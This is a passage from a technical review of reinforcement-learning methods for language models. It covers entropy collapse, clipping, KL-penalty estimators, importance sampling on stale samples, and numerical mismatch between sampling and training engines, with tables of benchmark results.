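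Jin and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training. It was 0.42 on AIME 2024, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Low entropy was, however, associated with overconfidence. After RL, the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them narrowed.

Other work also suggests that low entropy doesn't always hurt performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers minimise entropy on purpose and still report better performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods, including one called GTPO that drove entropy almost to zero early on. The 7-billion-weight model trained with GTPO still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The best method solved 77.2%, and the methods' rankings didn't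 follow their entropy.

Token entropy measures variety in wording, so it can stay high when a policy has lost all but one method of solving a problem but still phrases that method in many ways. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives an example in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while entropy over solution strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14. The paper derives a relation between entropy and reward similar to that of Cui and colleagues, but only for entropy over strategies. The most plausible reading of the evidence seems to be that a policy needs several different approaches to learn from, and that token entropy is an unreliable measure of how many it has.

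### Entropy bonuses and clipping limits

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the policy's entropy. This rewards the policy for spreading its probability over any tokens, sensible or not. The coefficient $\alpha$ is also hard to set. Jin and colleagues point out that a large coefficient makes entropy shoot up, while a small one has no effect. They used a version from earlier work that applies the bonus only when entropy is below a threshold and raises $\alpha$ step by step while entropy stays there.

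*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows how an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient can fail. Plain GRPO ran out of entropy after about 175 steps. With a standard bonus, entropy began to fluctuate wildly at about the same point, and test scores levelled off in both runs. With the paper's own method, AEnt, entropy stayed stable and test scores kept improving.

Changing the clipping limits can preserve variety without an entropy bonus. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the importance ratio, the objective rewards raising a token's probability from 0.01 only as far as 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. Because the upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens, *DAPO* raised it. The lower limit helps keep unlikely tokens available, because the objective stops rewarding reductions in their probability before it reaches zero. *Clip-Low Increases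 Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed both effects on mathematics problems, where entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

In experiments by Jin and colleagues, raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28 prevented the collapse and even made entropy grow. However, clipping limits have no effect when each batch gets only one update. The higher limit also isn't tied to a target entropy level, so it can keep pushing entropy up for as long as the run lasts.

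Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage, since those reduce entropy most. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update. KL-Cov charges them for moving away from the policy that sampled them. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) used KL-Cov on just 0.02% of tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training library verl, gives these averages over seven mathematics tests:

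| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The higher limit raised the 32B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 21.8% to 35.6% but lowered it on MATH-500 from 84.2% to 77.2%, so the extra variety reduced accuracy on easier problems.

Later runs with Clip-Cov have gone less well. In the comparison in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7B run with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all answers then failed, so most updates contained no reward differences for the model to learn from, and Clip-Cov rarely had any tokens to act on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set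 of practical lessons from RL runs, reports a milder case in which answers became too short after an early improvement. It also describes runs in which low entropy was a sign of useful specialisation, and advises developers to read entropy together with validation scores.

Raising the clipping limit to give rare tokens more room carries a risk. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, so a token at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01 times its advantage, while a token at 0.001 gets almost the full advantage, about a hundred times as much. If the rare token is a stray word in a correct answer, it gets this large push without having contributed to the answer's correctness. *STAPO* (2026) addresses the outsized updates that such tokens receive. Probability alone doesn't distinguish them from rare tokens that lead to a better solution, and suppressing both would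 work against the higher clipping limit.

### The KL penalty and its estimators

The KL penalty preserves variety by tying the policy to the reference model. If a policy could represent any distribution, the one that maximises reward minus the penalty would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a KL penalty toward the reference model, two correct answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under that model. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the first answer scores as well as one that gives both, and nothing in the objective restores the second.

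A larger $\beta$ makes the KL penalty limit how much the model can improve. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer. The best policy under the penalty solves it more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$, however long training lasts. Melo and colleagues found the same conflict when they tried a KL penalty to prevent collapse.

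Many implementations also don't apply the penalty that they appear to apply. The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible outputs, so software estimates it from the sampled tokens. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token. One estimator is $-\log u$, often called k1. Another is k3, which GRPO uses:

$$k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

Both have the correct average if the samples come from the current policy, and k3 has the advantage that it is never negative.

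The errors appear when software puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it. This treats the sampled tokens as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which tokens the policy samples. For k1, the resulting gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline term does, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. For k3, the average is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy.

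For a sampled token, the correct gradient of the KL penalty is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ times the gradient of the token's log-probability. The k3 estimator instead multiplies the log-probability gradient by $1-u$, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. If a token has become 100 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the correct factor is 4.6, but k3 gives 0.99. If it has become a tenth as probable, the correct factor is −2.3, but k3 gives −9. The k3 penalty is therefore weak on tokens whose probability has risen sharply, which is the drift developers most want to stop, and an occasional token with a very large $u$ can dominate an update.

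Developers can avoid both errors by subtracting k1 from the reward and treating it as a constant when they compute the gradient. Differentiating $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$ also gives the correct gradient on fresh samples.

### The echo trap in multi-turn agents

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models as agents, which act over several turns and get a response from their environment after each one. The environments were a two-choice gambling task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across slippery ice called FrozenLake, and a simulated web shop. With both PPO and GRPO, performance on the gambling task and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. The models wrote varied reasoning about the gambling task early in training, but later they repeated the same phrases. The paper calls this the echo trap.

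In FrozenLake with PPO, one warning sign was a sharp drop in the spread of rewards at step 40, while performance was still close to its best. The average reward collapsed at step 90. Gradients became very large at about the same time, and runs seldom recovered after that. Entropy was harder to interpret. It declined steadily in a healthy run and often rose or fluctuated erratically in a failing one, so a developer who watched only for low entropy would have missed those failures.

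Wang and colleagues responded with StarPO-S, which trains only on the prompts with the widest spread of rewards, removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the samples extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The gains for GRPO were smaller. Removing the KL penalty helped, which is some evidence against the view that the penalty is a general stabiliser, but the runs were short and mostly used models with 0.5 billion weights.

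The reasoning still got shorter. In Sokoban it fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, and models trained without written reasoning did about as well. The reward depended mainly on the outcome of the game, so a model could succeed by trial and error with reasoning that didn't match the board.

### Varied answers that ignore the prompt

A year later, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, described a failure that entropy can't detect even in principle. An agent may write many different pieces of reasoning for one situation and draw on the same stock of phrases for every other situation. They call this template collapse. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

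$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies for a given input $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Mutual information can fall to zero while conditional entropy stays high.

To estimate mutual information, Wang and colleagues compute the probability of each piece of reasoning in a batch under every prompt in that batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, it is usually most probable under its own prompt. Under complete template collapse, the right prompt comes first only as often as chance, which is 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. In their runs, this measure fell well before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, the best version of the measure had a modest rank correlation of 0.39 with final success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

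Their explanation involves two remedies for low entropy, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. When all attempts at a prompt get similar rewards, the gradient from the reward is weak, but the gradients from these two terms don't shrink. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance and found that the reward gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient of the other two terms was the same for all groups. They argue that these terms ignore the input and gradually erase the differences between prompts. The gradient sizes show that the terms dominate on low-variance prompts, but not that the KL term erases differences, since the reference model's own answers depend on the prompt.

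An experiment on Sokoban gives more direct support. It split the prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate run on each. The run on the highest-variance quarter reached 21.1% success and a mutual-information score of 0.95, compared with 11.0% and 0.73 for the run on the lowest-variance quarter. Their entropies were similar, at 2.02 and 1.87.

The proposed remedy keeps the prompts whose rewards vary most, until they account for a set share of the batch's total reward variance, such as 90%. Unlike dynamic sampling in *DAPO*, it can also drop prompts with a small but nonzero spread in rewards. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised PPO's best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. On FrozenLake, it lowered GRPO's best success rate from 70.9% to 67.9%, because rewards varied by similar amounts for all prompts and the filter discarded useful data. It also stopped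 helping when the environment was very random, since luck produced most of the spread in rewards.

One of their comparisons fits the theory poorly. When they kept every prompt but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. An agent can evidently improve at a task while its written reasoning becomes less specific to the situation, at least on a puzzle where the reasoning has little effect on the moves.

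## Learning from samples of an older model

The policy gradient formula averages over answers from the model being updated. In large runs, many answers in a batch come from an earlier version of that model, so the training software has to correct for the difference or limit it.

### Why samples go stale

A model generates an answer one token at a time, so extra GPUs let a developer generate more answers at once but can't make a long answer finish much sooner. Developers therefore generate a large batch of answers, split it into mini-batches and make one update on each. Only the first mini-batch comes from the current model. With eight mini-batches, the last comes from a model seven updates behind the current one. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes 16 updates per batch.

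In asynchronous systems, some GPUs keep generating answers while others train. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that sends new weights to the generating GPUs after every update without waiting for unfinished answers, so one answer can come from two versions of the model. It discards answers that are more than one update old. *Laminar* (2025) sets no such limit and reports that the model is typically fewer than three versions ahead when an answer is finished. A finished answer may then wait in a queue and become more outdated. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that admitting older answers slowed early learning.

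*DORA* (2026) argues that a small lag does almost no harm. In its data, answers that were one version old had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for fresh ones, because answers to hard problems take longer to generate and are more likely to span an update. Among problems of similar difficulty, stale and fresh answers were correct equally often. However, this comparison measures the quality of the answers, which one update barely changes, and not whether training on stale answers pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

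### The importance ratio

Samples from an old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ can still give the expected reward of the current policy if each one has the right weight:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\,R(x,y)$$

The fraction is the importance ratio for the whole answer. If the old policy gives an answer 10% of the time and the current one gives it 20% of the time, the answer appears in the samples half as often as it would under the current policy, so each copy counts double. The correction is exact on average as long as the old policy could have produced every answer the current one can.

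The ratio for an answer is the product of its token ratios, which makes it very unstable. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the product is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If each has become 1% less probable, it is about 0.00004. An answer with the larger weight would outweigh the rest of the batch. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, but not enough to remove the problem. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 3.2, or a factor of about 24 up or down in the answer's ratio.

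Some methods use the whole-answer ratio anyway and reject answers where it is extreme. One such method, a baseline in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), accepts or rejects each answer as a whole and gives every token of an accepted answer the unmodified ratio.

### What token-level correction leaves out

PPO and GRPO avoid the long product by weighting each token with its own ratio $\rho_t$. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, set out what this omits. The correct weight for token $t$ is

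$$\rho_1 \times \rho_2 \times \cdots \times \rho_t$$

because the current policy must first write the preceding text and then choose the token. Suppose the old policy began a proof by induction 10% of the time and the current policy does so 30% of the time, but both continue in the same way. All the later tokens have a ratio of 1. The current policy reaches that continuation three times as often, so its tokens should count three times as much, but token-level correction triples only the token where the choice was made. The resulting gradient is biased, though much less noisy than one that uses the full product.

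Zhang and colleagues propose weighting each token by only the product of the ratios up to that token. The ratios of later tokens average to one whatever came before, so for this purpose they add only noise. When the two policies are close, leaving them out makes the weight for token 100 of a 1,000-token answer about a tenth as variable. The product still varies more towards the end of an answer, so the method widens its clipping range on a logarithmic scale in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the token's position. On mathematics problems where the model could use Python code, the method had a higher average score than the GRPO and GSPO baselines with both a 4-billion and a 14-billion-weight model.

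The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that each token's advantage depends only on the text up to that token. The experiments use the final score of the whole answer, which also depends on how the old policy finished it, so some bias remains.

### PPO clipping on one token

Each token contributes $\rho_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ to the PPO gradient, or zero if PPO clips it. The table shows the factor $\rho_t A_t$ for a token that the old policy sampled with probability 0.10, with the usual clipping range of 0.2.

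| Current probability | Ratio | Factor if the advantage is +1 | Factor if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0 | −5.0 |

The zeros are the clipped cases, where the probability has risen above 0.12 with a positive advantage or fallen below 0.08 with a negative one. A clipped token's own term can't move its probability back into that range. With a negative advantage, the factor's magnitude grows without limit as the ratio rises. A token sampled at 0.001 that has since risen to 0.5 gets a factor of −500. Lowering its probability is sensible, since the token appeared in a poor answer and has become more probable, but a single token with that weight can dominate an update.

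Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a pessimistic bound because it is never higher than the unclipped one. Clipping removes the effect of changes that would make the objective look much better, but keeps the full effect of those that make it worse.

Importance sampling gives more weight to tokens that have become more likely under the current policy, which corrects for using samples from an older model. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) objects to these weights for positive advantages, because they reinforce tokens that have already gained probability more than tokens that have lost it. The paper describes this as a self-reinforcing loop. Changing the weights may help training, but it removes part of the correction.

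### GSPO and one ratio per answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blame noisy token weights for collapses in large GRPO runs at Alibaba's Qwen team. After some of these collapses, even returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings didn't rescue the run. Their method, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for each answer:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

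where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If 1,000 tokens each become 1% more probable, $s$ is 1.01 instead of 21,000. Every token gets the same weight, and clipping removes the gradient of a whole answer at once.

Averages move much less than individual ratios, so the clipping range has to be tiny. Zheng and colleagues allowed $s$ to fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the GRPO baseline. The probability of a whole answer can still change substantially. At the upper limit, a 1,000-token answer is about 1.5 times as probable as under the older model, and a 10,000-token answer is about 55 times as probable.

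The GSPO experiments used a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each batch was used for four updates. GSPO achieved higher training accuracy and better test scores than GRPO with the same amount of computation, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. A single update changed roughly 10% of the experts that the router chose for the same text, which made individual token ratios change sharply. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed routing replay, which reuses the earlier choice of experts, to converge properly.

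These results are stronger than the theory behind them. Zheng and colleagues argue that a token weight can't correct the distribution because it uses only one sample from each next-token distribution. But importance weights only have to be right on average, and a batch contains many tokens. Zhang and colleagues also note that the length-normalised ratio isn't the correct importance weight for the answer.

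*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights from a close variant of GSPO and kept its clipping. The learning curves with and without weights mostly overlapped. This is expected, because with clipping limits as narrow as 0.9997 and 1.0004, nearly all the remaining answers have weights very close to 1. GSPO's advantage therefore seems to come from leaving out answers that have drifted too far and from no longer giving tokens unequal weights. Clipping whole answers is coarse, however, and *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a reasoning trace as one unit, without distinguishing its segments.

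### CISPO and the tokens that clipping removes

*MiniMax-M1* reports a different problem with PPO's clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark a change in the reasoning. The base model gave them low probabilities, so their ratios tended to rise sharply after the first update on a batch. Clipping then removed them from the remaining updates. *DAPO*'s higher upper clipping limit helped less in this setting, which used 16 updates per batch.

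MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, limits the weight and keeps the gradient. For each token it maximises

$$\operatorname{sg}\big[\min(\rho_t,\ c)\big]\,A_t\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the cap and "sg" tells the software to treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. With a cap of 2, the token in the last row of the table would get factors of 2 and −2 instead of 0 and −5. No token drops out, and no weight can grow without limit. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 with half as many training steps.

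MiniMax kept CISPO for its next generation of models, described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent RL methods for language models. The risk is that CISPO never stops a token from contributing to the gradient, so a token in a correct answer can keep gaining probability through all 16 updates, however much it has already gained.

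### Limiting how much probability moves

In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the importance ratio is the wrong quantity to limit. PPO is a simplified version of trust-region methods, which keep the new policy close enough to the sampling policy for the estimated improvement to be reliable. The theory can measure closeness by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the whole vocabulary. PPO's ratio comes from one sampled token and so is only a noisy estimate of that distance.

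The probability ratio overestimates how far the policy has moved for rare tokens and underestimates it for common ones. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is about 0.81 and PPO does not clip it, although 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens.

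Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) removes a token's gradient if the model's distribution has moved too far from the one that sampled the token and the update would push the token's probability further from the probability it had when sampled. The simplest version measures distance by the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A version that also tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

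Qi and colleagues tested whether clipping holds back rare tokens by switching it off in a GRPO run for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but sped up learning only a little. With only the lower limit removed, the model learned quickly at first, then got worse as entropy collapsed. Removing both limits worked best. These results support their account of rare tokens, at least for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

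They studied instability by training a 1.5-billion-weight model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. CISPO and an unclipped policy gradient both collapsed, while DPPO came close to 100%. They then changed the unclipped run to ignore any token with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by 0.5 or more since sampling. This prevented the collapse, even though such tokens made up at most 0.5% of updates. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent it.

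This is good evidence that a few very large reductions in token probability cause most of the damage. It is weaker evidence against PPO's ratio, because ordinary clipping would also remove any token whose probability has fallen by at least 0.5. Such a token always has a ratio of 0.5 or less.

In larger experiments on models with 8 and 30 billion weights, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper limit and finished with higher scores. CISPO collapsed in one of these settings. Qi and colleagues also derive a guaranteed minimum improvement, but it is weak for long answers. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound subtracts $2T(T-1)D^2$ from the estimated gain, where $T$ is the answer length and $D$ is the largest total variation at any token position. With 1,000 tokens and $D = 0.001$, it subtracts about 2, while the reward can rise by at most 1, so the evidence for DPPO comes from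 its experiments.

### When the token-level objective is a good approximation

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, give a more favourable account of token-level correction. If each token ratio is $1 + \delta_t$, with $\delta_t$ small, then the ratio for the whole answer is

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

The approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more changes together. If the probabilities of 1,000 tokens each rise by 0.001%, both sides are about 1.01. If they each rise by 1%, the left side is about 21,000 and the right side is 11. Differentiating the right side gives the REINFORCE gradient with one ratio per token, so the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the whole-answer objective.

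Zheng and colleagues then split each token's ratio into two causes of change:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability computed by the software that generated the answer, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training software computes with the same weights. Their quotient measures how much the two programs disagree, which they do even on fresh samples. The other factor, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, measures staleness. In a mixture-of-experts model, a different choice of experts can distort both factors.

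To test the theory, they built a deliberately simple algorithm, MiniRL. It uses the reward minus the group's average as the advantage, weights each token by the full ratio up to a maximum of 5, and applies PPO-style clipping based only on the staleness factor. They again started from a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems with a verifier. Each update used 1,024 answers, 16 for each of 64 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The sampling software ran at lower numerical precision than the training software, which made the discrepancy unusually large. They tested on 90 competition problems, with 32 answers to each. The study took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

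With one update per batch, the samples came from the current model, so the weight corrected only for differences in software. Plain MiniRL was the most stable version and scored best. Without the correction, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Dividing by answer length kept training stable but lowered the scores. Routing replay did not help.

Stable training had different requirements when the data was stale. When each batch was used for two or four updates, training collapsed early unless the run had both clipping and routing replay. With four or eight updates, the form of replay that copies the experts chosen by the sampling software worked best. Once training was stable, runs with fresh and stale data reached similar peak scores. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, three versions fine-tuned on the outputs of different existing models also finished at about the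 same level.

These results only partly support the theory. Dividing by length invalidates the approximation, but the run that did this didn't collapse, so a poor approximation doesn't always make training unstable. The study also includes no comparison between MiniRL and GSPO, which leaves open which works better. Five months earlier, several of the same researchers had called GRPO's token-level objective ill-posed and reported that GSPO needed no routing replay.

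MiniRL collapsed in the 1.5-billion-weight test by Qi and colleagues, who attribute this to its reference point for clipping. MiniRL measures only how far a token's probability has moved from its value under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so a token can avoid clipping even when its current probability is far from the one it was sampled with. A stable version of DPPO also collapsed when they changed it to use the same reference point. Using the sampling software's probabilities as the reference also removes the need to recompute them, which they estimate reduces training computation by about 25%.

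## When sampling and training software disagree

Large RL runs usually use two programs with copies of the same weights. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the answers, and a training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. Developers tune the first mainly for speed and the second mainly for numerical accuracy, so the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This difference is called the training-inference mismatch, and it exists even on samples generated with the current weights.

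### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a program adds 1 to 256 and then adds another 1, each result rounds back to 256. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. GPU code often keeps running totals at higher precision, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

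*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to two sources. The sampling and training engines use different kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. Even a shared kernel can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, because the GPU divides the work into different blocks.

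Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but some are much larger. In one example with Qwen3-8B, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine's most likely next token was a colon followed by a line break. In training runs with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability was small in every batch, but the largest was sometimes close to 1, which means the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

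Some developers run the inference engine in FP8, an 8-bit format, accepting a larger mismatch in exchange for faster generation. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that when training stays in BF16, the mismatch gets worse as mixture-of-experts models get larger. Using FP8 for both training and inference removes the part of the mismatch that comes from rounding to fewer bits.

The size of the mismatch also depends on the GPU. In *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a blog post that summarises work on the problem, Lu (2025) lists typical KL divergences between the sampling and training engines as 0.0005 to 0.001 on H20 GPUs, 0.001 to 0.01 on L20s and 0.01 to 1 on A100s. Lu doesn't say which experiments these figures come from.

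### Why expert routing amplifies the difference

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router picks the highest-scoring experts at each layer. If the model uses four experts and the fourth and fifth scores are almost equal, a rounding error can swap their order. The token then goes through a different sub-network, and every later layer receives a different input.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, with a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) as a control. They loaded each model into two engines and compared the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens at 6,000 positions. In the mixture-of-experts model, 9.87% of the differences exceeded 0.5 and the largest was 10.5, compared with 0.003% and a largest difference of 1.0 in the dense model. The engines chose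 different experts in an average of 3.7 of the mixture-of-experts model's 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions.

The differences in probability grew with the number of layers where the routing differed. But even at positions where the engines chose the same experts in every layer, the standard deviation was 0.24, three times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues therefore call routing a major amplifier of the mismatch but not its only source. Different routing for earlier tokens may explain some of the remainder, since later tokens depend on the model's internal results for earlier ones.

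### Four runs that collapsed

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance ran into the problem while using GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using tools. Each training step in their four failed runs used 1,024 answers, 16 for each of 64 prompts, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Some runs made one update per batch, while others split the batch into four parts and made an update on each. Learning was stable at first, but then the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) exploded and the model collapsed.

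Liu and colleagues first checked the usual causes, but none of the standard fixes worked. Runs with one update per batch had also failed, so stale samples couldn't be the whole explanation, and they began to suspect the software. They later corrected several derivations and readings of figures in their account, and limited their claims to the runs that support them.

Lu adds two details that fit a numerical explanation. A run that collapses on L20 GPUs can become stable as soon as it resumes from a checkpoint on H20s with the same code. Tools also return text unlike the model's own writing, which leads the model to produce more low-probability tokens, and the mismatch does the most harm on those tokens.

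### From a difference in log-odds to a weight

The mismatch is one of the two factors in the importance ratio, alongside staleness. For a sampled token, let $p$ be its probability according to the training engine and $q$ its probability according to the inference engine. The mismatch ratio is $k = p/q$, and Yu and colleagues show that

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

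Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is about 1.02 for a token with $p = 0.99$ and 2.55 for one with $p = 0.1$, so the same disagreement barely changes the weight of a confident token but more than doubles that of an unlikely one. In the mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by a factor of 1.8 between the most and least confident tokens, while the typical size of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 320,000.

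Because $k$ is an importance weight, multiplying each token's gradient by $k$ corrects exactly, on average, for the difference between the sampling and training software's probabilities for that token, but not for the difference in their probabilities for the preceding text.

The problem with these weights is their high variance. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.5. The token appears once in 1,000 samples on average, with a weight of 500. If only one other token is possible, the other 999 samples each have a weight of about 0.5. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is about 250, compared with 1 if the engines agreed. Most batches miss the rare token, and a batch that includes it produces a very large update.

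Yu and colleagues found such extremes in a mixture-of-experts model after RL, where tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the correction weights. Their upper bound on the gradient estimate's error was more than twenty times as high with exact correction as without it.

Correcting whole answers makes variance a bigger problem. Li and Liu (2025) show that a whole-answer weight is unbiased but that its variance can grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $\chi^2$ measures the disagreement per token and $T$ is the number of tokens. With $\chi^2 = 0.01$, this factor is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 440 million for 2,000.

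### Limiting or dropping the weights

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces the weight with $\min(k, C)$, where $C$ is a fixed cap such as 2. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* introduced TIS to address this mismatch. It reports that TIS improves training in ordinary BF16 runs and keeps training stable even when the inference engine uses much lower precision. IcePop instead sets the weight to zero if $k$ falls outside a range. Lu gives 0.5 to 5 as a typical range.

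Other methods drop whole answers. As Lu describes it, DeepSeek-V3.2 drops an answer if its advantage is negative and its tokens have become, on average, much less probable than they were at sampling time. The average is over log-probabilities, so length alone doesn't make an answer more likely to be dropped. The method keeps answers with positive advantages, on the argument that training on them still moves the model in a useful direction.

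Yu and colleagues' own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), uses a cap that depends on the token's probability:

$$\min\big(k,\ 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

This is the same as limiting $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $1+\lambda$, so it treats a given disagreement in log-odds the same way for every token. With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 3.07 for a token with $p = 0.1$ and 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$. TIS with a cap of 2 would reduce the weight of 2.55 in the earlier example, while CIS leaves it unchanged. In practice, CIS also needs a minimum value of 0.005 for $1-p$, because otherwise it acts on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities.

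They compared these corrections by training three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, with three random seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.93% | 35.21% | 67.84% |
| No correction | 30.99% | 35.83% | 68.26% |
| Exact ratio | 32.48% | 35.47% | 68.72% |
| TIS | 31.40% | 36.02% | 69.14% |
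| IcePop | 34.18% | 36.73% | 68.99% |
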